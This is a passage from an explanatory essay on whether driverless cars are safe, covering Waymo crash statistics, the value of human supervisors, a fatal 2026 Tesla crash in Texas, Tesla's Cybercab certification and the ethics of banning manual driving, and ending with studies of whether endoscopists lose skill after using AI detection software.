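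Some of the detailed results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, which reduces the number of people who could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

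The study's analysis is independent, but the mileage and most of the crash descriptions come from Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Neither comparison covers motorways, which Waymo's cars have only recently begun to use. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

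The findings about Waymo do not extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human-driven cars used as a benchmark, while those of General Motors' Cruise crashed considerably more often.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and prove very little about its safety. If a fleet averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is about e^(−rm), where e is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet with no fatal crashes therefore has to drive about 3 ÷ *r* miles before anyone can be 95% confident that its rate is below *r*.

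RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this calculation to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. The national rate has more recently been around 1.2, which gives 250 million. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

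Waymo has now driven about that far, but the national rate is the wrong comparison. It covers every kind of road, including motorways, where Waymo has driven little. It also counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. Comparing a fleet's crashes with national deaths therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

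Teoh and colleagues provide a closer match. In their four urban areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show statistically that its rate is lower. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles studied, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a third of the time.

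Waymo's cars have since been involved in a fatal crash. According to *Data*, an Arizona news article on the company's crash figures, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another driver hit him and drove off. These statistics count a fatal crash whoever caused it, and each one raises the distance a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety.

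| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |

Waymo has had three crashes in the category of serious injury or death, so roughly three at most were fatal. At the rate for the four urban areas, an average driver would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, an average driver would do at least that well about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, an average driver would do so about 2% of the time. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but doesn't establish it. The estimate of six may also be too high, because the human rate includes fast suburban roads that Waymo uses less. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the category if it cannot get the police report in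 time, so its count may be too low.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not publish a separate one. It has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the road data on serious injuries.

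Waymo's software also changes while the company accumulates enough miles for a reliable crash rate, so a rate based on its full history partly describes programs it no longer uses. The company drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

### When supervision lowers the number of crashes

All of these studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. They do not compare the same cars with and without a supervisor, which takes a separate calculation with three quantities:

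- *e* is the rate of system errors that would cause a crash if nobody intervened.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the supervisor catches in time.
- *w* is the rate of crashes that the supervisor causes by intervening wrongly.

Without a supervisor, the system's errors cause *e* crashes. If a supervisor catches a share *c* of those errors but causes *w* crashes through her own mistakes, the total is *e* × (1 − *c*) + *w*. She therefore reduces crashes only if *c* is greater than *w* ÷ *e*.

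The figures below are invented, and the rates are per million miles.

| Illustration | *e* | *c* | *w* | Crashes without a supervisor | Crashes with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, attentive supervisor | 50 | 90% | 0.3 | 50 | 5.3 |
| Strong system, inattentive supervisor | 0.5 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Strong system, attentive supervisor | 0.5 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A supervisor makes the weak system safer if she catches even 1% of its errors, so removing her would be reckless. She makes the strong system safer only if she catches more than 60%. An attentive supervisor still helps, but an inattentive one makes the car more dangerous than it would be without her.

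A supervisor who has stopped paying attention may also stop intervening, in which case *w* falls along with *c*. If she never intervened, she would neither prevent nor cause crashes. If *w* in the second case were 0.1 instead of 0.3, she would reduce crashes slightly, from 0.5 to 0.45.

### Why people catch less as the software improves

Supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, partly because they lose attention and practice, as Bainbridge described and studies of drivers have since recorded. Using the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or one in every 5 million miles. At that rate, a supervisor who covered 120 miles a shift for 240 shifts a year would wait more than 170 years on average to encounter such a crash.

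A second reason would apply even to a supervisor who never got bored. Engineers can most easily find and fix the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles. Ninety are obvious, and the supervisor catches 95% of them. Ten are subtle, and she catches 30%. She therefore catches 88.5 of the 100. The engineers then fix 89 of the obvious errors and half of the subtle ones. Of the six that remain, she catches 2.45 on average, or 41%, although she is as alert as before.

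This tendency has exceptions. Software can become very good at avoiding collisions and still make errors that any attentive adult would spot, as when Waymo's cars drove past school buses and into closed construction zones. Where errors are rare but obvious and slow to unfold, *c* could stay high, and the case for a human supervisor is stronger than the overall crash rate suggests.

### The Texas crash

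A crash on 19 June 2026 appears to be an example of *w*. At about 8 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed Martha Avila, aged 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation for city streets.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

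It is unclear why he pressed the pedal. He said he had passed out, according to Campbell (2026), *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. He never used the brake, and he faces a manslaughter charge and a lawsuit from Avila's family. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If he was unconscious, he did not decide to intervene, so *w* has to include accidental inputs as well as bad decisions.

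If the preliminary finding holds, the crash shows that *w* is greater than zero, because a person's input can replace a system's with something far worse. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that the same car would have been safer without a driver, which depends on how many errors drivers of these cars correct. Drivers of ordinary cars also press the accelerator when they shouldn't, so partial automation may not have added to this danger.

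The finding is also little evidence of how well Tesla's software drives, and the software has enough suspected errors that it needs an attentive supervisor. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The agency is also looking into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology.

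A better design might keep the supervisor but limit the harm she can do. Regulation 157 lets a system weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. A similar rule for partial automation might have stopped a car from going through a junction towards a house when its driver fully pressed the accelerator. The rule would need care, because a car that wrongly suppressed the accelerator input could strand its driver on a railway crossing.

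### Crashes that people prevented

Investigators study crashes, so they see supervisors fail far more often than they see them prevent a crash by braking in time. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which driver assistance was believed to be in use, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

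*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) tried to count the collisions that trained operators prevented while supervising Waymo's cars over 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not taken over. In one of these, another vehicle cut in front of the Waymo car and immediately braked.

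On these figures, the operators prevented about six in ten contacts. They may have prevented a higher share of the avoidable ones, because an operator in a stopped car can do little about being hit from behind. The estimate depends on Waymo's simulations, and most of the contacts would have been minor. But it is direct evidence that paid, trained operators caught many errors while Waymo was still developing the software, and it suggests that the company was right to use them.

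Companies put human supervisors in the cars whose software is least ready, so a higher crash rate in supervised cars doesn't show that supervisors cause crashes. Chen and Shladover found such a difference in San Francisco, where supervised test cars crashed more often than Waymo's driverless ones. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets with and without supervisors, but it would need an enormous number of miles if the software were good.

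### What a supervisor costs

Supervision can reduce crashes and still be a poor use of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supervisor costs $40 an hour and the car averages 15 mph. Supervision then costs $2.67 a mile, or $2.67 million per million miles. In the weak system above, the supervisor prevents 44.7 crashes over that distance, at about $60,000 per crash prevented. In the strong system, even the attentive supervisor prevents only 0.15 crashes, at nearly $18 million per crash prevented. Most of those crashes would not seriously injure anyone, so a city could probably save more people by spending the money on safer junctions.

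The expense could also cause deaths indirectly. If the operator's wages raise fares, some passengers will go back to cars with human drivers, which have about 2.8 more reportable crashes per million miles on the IIHS figures. In the strong system, losing about 5% of the miles to human drivers would cancel the 0.15 crashes that the attentive supervisor prevents. Passengers who switched to a bus would not have this effect.

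### The cost of waiting

The efficiency argument also applies to delay. RAND's 2017 study *The Enemy of Good* modelled American road deaths over several decades. It compared introducing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some. Waymo cites the study when asked why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

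An example shows why introducing automated cars early usually saves more lives. Suppose they could replace human driving that causes 4,000 deaths a year, and they are 10% safer now and will be 90% safer in ten years. Introducing them now would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over the decade. Waiting ten years would save none of those lives, and the better cars would arrive on the same date either way. If experience on the road helps engineers improve the cars faster, introducing them early saves even more lives.

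Early crashes can change the result by turning the public against the technology. If one terrible crash at the end of the decade led to a two-year ban on the better cars, which would have saved 3,600 lives a year, 7,200 more people would die. That is more than the number saved by early introduction. RAND warned in 2016 that a backlash could put a stop to the industry.

Such a backlash is quite possible. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down automated driving programmes. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. In the other, in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company that starts too early can therefore set back its competitors as well as itself. The argument for starting early is strongest for a company that already has good evidence of safety. The RAND study gives little support to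 a company that only expects to be 10% better and can't yet prove it.

### Shared failures, consent and who bears the risk

Average crash rates also don't account for the risk that many cars will fail together. A drunk driver endangers the people near one car, but a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities at the same time because its cars had trouble with construction sites. To use invented figures, if a bad update reached 3,000 cars and gave each a 1% chance of a serious crash before the company withdrew it, there would be about 30 serious crashes, ten times as many as Waymo has recorded in its history.

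The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates do not account for this, because they are calculated on the assumption that crashes are independent. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the data come only from urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. A good record on those roads is weak evidence about an event that has not happened yet.

This is one of the better arguments for a person in each car, because three thousand supervisors could respond separately to a bad update. But the failure would come after months without a problem, when *c* is likely to be at its lowest. Sending each update to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage more cheaply, and the company can correct an error in every car through the same connection that spread it.

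Consent is a harder problem because robotaxis also expose people who didn't choose to ride in them, such as cyclists, to risk. A cyclist could reasonably object to a new risk that others impose on her for profit, even if it replaces a larger one. Her objection is weaker if she herself is safer as a result. Waymo's figures suggest that pedestrians and cyclists gain at least as much safety as other road users, though the IIHS study had too few crashes with either group to confirm this.

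A human supervisor doesn't remove this problem, because bystanders haven't agreed to depend on the supervisor either. Martha Avila, for example, had no say in whether the car outside her house had a driver who could override its software.

Only Waymo currently publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, and it does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and to count supervised and driverless miles separately. Regulators could then compare a company's crash rates before and after it removes its supervisors.

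## Tesla's Cybercab and the argument over ending manual driving

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of two-seat Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Waymo's robotaxis still have a steering wheel, though nobody uses it during a ride. Some philosophers argue that once driverless cars are safe enough, the law should stop people from driving.

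### What a Cybercab passenger can decide

A passenger books the car through Tesla's app and chooses a destination within the service area, but she can't book a ride late at night. To get out early, she can press a stop button, which is designed to make the car pull over when it is safe and connect her to Tesla's support staff, according to IBTimes Australia's *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin*. The doors also have mechanical releases in case the power fails, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026).

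A Waymo passenger has much the same choices as a Cybercab passenger, so removing the steering wheel matters mainly when something goes wrong. A police officer can drive a Waymo car out of the way. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that emergency workers can move a Cybercab using its touchscreen after a camera on the door pillar checks their identification. A passenger whose Cybercab stops in a bad place has to rely on the software or Tesla's staff, or leave the car.

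### The federal audit and the school-zone petition

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government checks afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 cars on the day the service began, and sent Tesla 21 questions a week later. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026), a Czech account, identifies four standards that assume a human driver.

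| Standard | Subject | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | A driver who uses them |
| 111 | Rear visibility | A driver who looks in mirrors |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | A driver who sees its warning lights |
| 135 | Brakes | A driver who brakes with a foot |

The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to satisfy because it specifies a foot control, which the Cybercab doesn't have. Tesla may have decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver, and NHTSA is examining how much the certification depends on such decisions. The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted a temporary wheel and pedals for the tests and then removed them.

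Amazon's Zoox took the slower route of applying for an exemption from parts of eight standards. The exemption, granted in July 2026, limits Zoox to deploying 2,500 vehicles a year, a limit that does not apply under Tesla's self-certification.

Tesla answered the questions by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the answers confidential. The only substantial document it left public was a 30-page guide for emergency workers. By early November, NHTSA had not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. The audit could end without action or lead to a recall. NHTSA is rewriting several standards, including the one on brake pedals, but the existing ones apply until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

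A separate petition concerns how well the software drives, which none of these four standards covers. It alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA received the petition, with links to three videos, on 23 September and began evaluating whether to grant it on 9 October, according to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency listed no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, a passenger who notices a school-zone sign has no pedal to slow the car with. She can press the stop button, but that interrupts her trip.

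### Sparrow and Howard's argument against human drivers

People who worry about cars without steering wheels usually worry about the passenger. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, are more concerned about everyone else on the road. They argue that selling driverless cars is wrong until they are safer than human drivers, and that driving should be illegal once they are. Their argument has three premises:

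- People may not impose risks on others who haven't consented, unless the risks are reasonably necessary for the benefits of motor travel.
- Driverless cars will put other people at less risk than human drivers do.
- Driverless cars will provide the same benefits, which are transport and convenience.

If all three are true, a person who chooses to drive puts others at extra risk for no good reason. Sparrow and Howard compare this person to a drunk driver, whose drinking also puts others at extra risk. They accept that people may risk their own lives, so the argument depends only on the danger to others.

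### Whether the extra risk is large enough to matter

Public support for drunk-driving laws suggests that many people accept the first premise. But people also tolerate plenty of unnecessary risks. Runners could knock someone over on a pavement, yet they are allowed to run there even when they could use a treadmill. Most countries don't set speed limits as low as they could, even though lower limits would save lives.

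How much the extra risk from manual driving matters depends on whether it is counted per driver or across many drivers. On the IIHS figures, human drivers have about 2.8 more reportable crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, that is 0.028 extra crashes a year, or one every 36 years. For 100 million such drivers, it is 2.8 million extra crashes a year.

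At the human rate in those cities, 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that driver would be in a fatal crash about once every 4,500 years, but her chance of being in one over 50 years of driving is about 1 in 90. A driverless car could at most eliminate that risk, which includes crashes that she didn't cause or that kill only her.

Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reject the idea that the risk of ordinary traffic is too small to count, and add that people don't accept risks of this size without some compensation. Today drivers compensate one another, since each puts the others at risk and each gets to travel. If most people used safer driverless cars, a person who still drove would benefit from the lower risk they pose to her while posing a higher risk to them. That seems unfair even if the risk she adds is small.

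### Safer than which driver

Waymo's crash record supports the second premise, but only for Waymo's cars on city streets. The Cybercab's record is still too short to support much of a conclusion. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts four crashes in the driverless service, all at 5 mph or less, and four in test cars with steering wheels.

The comparison is also with an average driver, but a ban would apply to every driver. Suppose driverless cars have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A reckless driver with 12 imposes a large extra risk, a careful one with 1.5 imposes a very small one, and an expert with 1.1 imposes none. So the argument doesn't show that the expert does wrong by driving.

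Sparrow and Howard recognise that a driverless car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because young or reckless drivers cause a large share of deaths. A ban on manual driving at that point would force some careful drivers to take slightly more risk than if they drove themselves, for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard think governments should accept this because more people would die if they waited. They also expect that once driverless cars are as safe as the average driver, engineers will quickly make them as safe as the best, though this was a prediction they could not demonstrate.

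The premise also leaves out a third kind of car, in which a person could steer while software prevented her from hitting anyone. This would extend a power that Regulation 157 already gives to lane keeping systems. If such a car cut the extra risk to others by 90%, a ban would have to be justified by the remaining 10%. Such cars seem a better first step than a ban, since they would protect pedestrians and still let people drive.

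### Whether a passenger gets the same benefits

Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, explains more carefully when a new technology makes an old practice wrong. He argues that it is wrong to continue a practice that causes significant harm if a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and functionally equivalent, meaning that it does the same job. Because people disagree about which functions are essential, he accepts a less exact equivalent when the harm is severe.

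By this test, the Cybercab does not yet make driving wrong for most people. It serves only a few cities, doesn't run late at night and carries two people, so a family of four would need two cars. Those limits may disappear as Tesla and its competitors expand. It is harder to settle whether driving is itself one of the benefits, since a driverless car can get a woman to the coast as well as she could drive herself but can't give her the experience of driving there.

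### From wrong to illegal

Turner points out that even if driving becomes wrong under his principle, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid it. Dakota Digital Academy's *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* argues that a duty to use a self-driving car needs far more justification than permission to use one, because a duty makes every other choice wrong.

Sparrow and Howard don't expect a sudden ban on manual driving, because cars last more than a decade and many people are attached to driving. They suggest that governments could forbid the manufacture of new cars with manual controls, or forbid people to drive by hand if their car can drive itself. The second rule would give people who like driving a reason to keep old cars without modern safety features, which are the most important cars to replace for safety.

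Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compare manual driving to drunk driving and defend a ban on making, selling and buying new standard vehicles, if certain conditions hold. They argue that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would support compulsory use of driverless cars. Both policies protect other people as well as the person who complies. But giving up driving means losing an activity for life, whereas a vaccination takes a few minutes, so the comparison is strongest for people who see driving only as a way to get somewhere.

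In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) looks for a right that would block a ban on manual driving. He fails to derive one from freedom of movement, which is unsurprising because passengers can move freely too. He finds more support in the consequences of letting people drive, but a right based on consequences is less secure because it could weaken if the safety gap between human and automated driving grew.

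### Driving as a skill and as a chore

The philosopher Matthew Crawford defends driving as a skilled and self-directed activity. On this view, a driver judges the grip on a wet bend, decides whether a gap is big enough and turns off when a side road looks interesting. A Cybercab passenger still chooses the destination but leaves most of these other choices to the software. *Driving Into the Future*, a paper on the history and prospects of driving, similarly describes the satisfaction of "controlling one's own destiny on the open highway", but adds that pollution and other harms count against driving.

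Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that people exercise agency and express their personality by driving. But they discuss this mainly as a reason people buy cars, and leave it out when they list what people would lose under a ban. This is a gap in their argument, because a risk isn't needless if taking it is the only way to get something worth having.

However, the gap doesn't defeat the argument. A mountaineer who loves climbing mostly risks her own life, while a motorist who loves driving also risks the lives of cyclists, who get nothing from the motorist's enjoyment. The freedom to take modest risks therefore supports the mountaineer's claim much more strongly than the motorist's. Enjoyment can justify a small risk to others, as it does for the runner on the pavement, but it can't justify every risk.

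People don't value all driving equally. The same woman may love driving a mountain road on Sunday and hate queuing for the ring road on Monday. Software that drives her through the queue gives her an hour to read, but if it also takes over the mountain road, she loses something she practised and was proud of. One way to tell the two kinds of driving apart is to ask whether she would still drive if she didn't need to get anywhere. A self-driving car with a steering wheel lets her decide on each trip whether to drive. A Cybercab doesn't give her that choice, though nobody has to use one, while a ban on manual driving would remove it from every trip on a public road.

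Drivers may find it difficult to keep only the driving they enjoy. Bainbridge's argument about operators suggests that a driver who hands over the commute gets less practice, and so may be more dangerous when she drives a mountain road for pleasure.

Müller and Gogoll would ban manual driving only from regular traffic, and they look for a way to accommodate people who enjoy it. One way would be a closed track, which would preserve the skill and much of the pleasure while protecting bystanders. People would still lose the freedom to drive themselves to a friend's house or leave town on an impulse.

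### Privacy and dependence on the fleet owner

Some defenders of driving fear surveillance more than the loss of a skill. According to a reply by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the journalist Charles Cooke proposed a constitutional right to drive because he feared the state would ban driving and people would then travel under constant observation. A robotaxi company has to know where it picks up and drops off a passenger, which may reveal, for example, that she visits a cancer clinic. The Cybercab also has a cabin camera used to check for mess and forgotten belongings between rides, and a green light shows when the camera is on.

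This is a good reason to strictly limit what data companies may keep and who they may share it with, but a weaker reason to prefer manual driving, because many cars with steering wheels also collect data. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, points a camera at the driver's face while the system is in use.

Dependence on the company is harder to avoid, even for someone who owns the car. On 13 November 2026, Tesla began taking orders for Cybercabs from invited private customers. The car costs $29,990 and can't be used without a $299 monthly subscription, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Together, the car and subscription cost nearly $48,000 over five years, before tax, insurance and electricity. Owners can travel only within Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida, and may not use the car to earn money. Tesla also imposes strict rules against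 modifying or reselling it, Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports.

Unlike the owner of an ordinary car, a Cybercab owner can't take the car to another state, or keep using it if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, unless Tesla or a successor allows it. Sparrow and Howard expected owners of driverless cars to rent them out when they weren't using them, which would have given owners some independence, but Tesla keeps that business for itself.

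Robotaxi passengers also depend on decisions they have no part in. After California barred Waymo from motorways in November, Waymo paused motorway trips in every American city it serves. The pause may have been sensible, but if manual driving were illegal, passengers who relied on those trips couldn't have driven themselves instead. Any government considering a ban on manual driving would therefore need to guarantee service during outages and prevent one company from controlling all travel in a city.

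### People who cannot drive

A blind man can go out alone in a Cybercab, and he loses nothing when a carmaker removes the steering wheel, since he could never use it. Texas requires neither a human driver nor a driving licence while the automated system is on, according to Centrum.cz, so he can legally travel alone.

The best available estimate of this benefit is a projection. Sparrow and Howard cite a 2016 study by Harper and colleagues, which estimated that driverless cars could increase total vehicle miles by up to 14% if non-drivers, older people and people with restrictive medical conditions travelled more. This suggests that many people now stay at home when they would rather go out. Showing that they have made the extra trips would require records of how often disabled and older people use robotaxis, compared with how often they went out before.

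The extra travel would add some crashes, but far fewer than the safer cars could prevent. If total travel rose by 14% and every car had Waymo's crash rate, which the IIHS found to be 68% below the human rate, total crashes would still fall by about 64%.

Software also removes only one barrier to travel. The floor of a Cybercab is 16.5 inches above the ground, and a wheelchair user who can't move into a car seat needs a ramp and space inside. Cost keeps other people from driving. Early passengers said Cybercab fares were lower than Model Y fares on the same routes, but a person who can't afford a car may not be able to afford a daily robotaxi either. Sparrow and Howard suggest shared driverless minibuses to and from railway stations, which would probably help more of these people.

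These benefits are a strong argument for allowing driverless cars and for subsidising them where fares are too high, but they add little to the case for banning manual driving, because the blind man can take a robotaxi whether or not his neighbour still drives. A ban could even make it harder for people on low incomes to get around, since they may own an old car and be unable to replace it.

### What people say they want

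In a 2016 survey of 618 Americans, Schoettle and Sivak found that 45.8% preferred cars with no self-driving ability, 38.7% preferred partial self-driving and 15.5% preferred full self-driving. When asked about completely self-driving cars, 94.5% wanted a steering wheel and pedals "or some other controls". *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, cites these results as an example of resistance to automation.

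Most respondents who preferred full self-driving also wanted controls. They made up 15.5% of the sample, while only 5.5% of all respondents did without controls. Even if all of that 5.5% preferred full self-driving, the remaining 10% who preferred it, nearly two-thirds of the group, wanted the car to do the driving but also wanted some way to intervene.

The survey is a decade old, and probably few respondents had ridden in a driverless car, so it can't show what Americans want now. The wording is also ambiguous, because "some other controls" might include a stop button like the Cybercab's. Someone who wanted only a stop button would count towards the 94.5% without wanting to drive.

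Fear of driverless cars is poor evidence of how much people value control. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that Americans will overcome their fear of rides with "no control". But a frightened passenger may want a steering wheel only because she thinks the software will crash. She may sit calmly in a train or a taxi, where she has no controls either, because she trusts the driver. Another person may trust the software completely and still want to drive because he enjoys it. Researchers who ask only about fear would wrongly count the passenger as someone who values control and overlook the person who enjoys driving.

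A better survey would ask people whether they wanted a steering wheel, then ask again, assuming that the car crashed a third as often as they did and that using the wheel would make it less safe. Anyone who then decided against the wheel had wanted control mainly for safety. People who still wanted the wheel would be giving up some safety for control, and the survey could ask how much more they would pay for a car that had one. Cybercab ridership can't show how much people value control either, because riders may simply want the cheapest ride.

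Companies and governments may be able to reduce fear of driverless cars with better crash data and more experience, but these give someone who values driving for itself no reason to stop. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, based on interviews with people working on the technology, found that some of them saw the public as a problem, including citizens whose scepticism they thought irrational. One said that changing the world for the better would require "educating the public". That makes sense for people who overestimate how often the cars crash, but it doesn't answer those who know the figures and would still rather drive.

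## Doctors, navigation users and people who supervise AI agents

Bainbridge predicted that people would get worse at work they hand over to machines. The clearest attempts to measure this since then come from fields other than driving. Some studies measure skill (how well people do a task unaided), and others measure attention (how carefully people check a machine that does the task for them).

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

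In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the video.

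In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software's arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

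| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

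The number of diagnostic examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, but the doctors may have been no busier than before. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The more important problem is that the suspension could have changed which patients the doctors saw. The study also has no record of how long they spent looking for growths, so it can't rule out that they hurried.

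The rate fell at all four centres, and it fell most at the two where it had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression would explain the differences between centres better than it would explain the fall at all four.

The result with the software on is harder to explain by a loss of unaided skill alone. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. If it was not, either something else lowered detection in the later period, or the doctors relied on the software so much that its help did not make up for their reduced effort.

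Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially since the doctors still did 47% of these examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the study recorded a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability, and attention may return much faster than a lost skill would.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

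### A Norwegian trial without lasting skill loss

The closest study to a replication did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

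| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a modest decline, but not one as large as in Poland.

However, the two studies tested different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. A temporary loss would be consistent with a lapse of attention.

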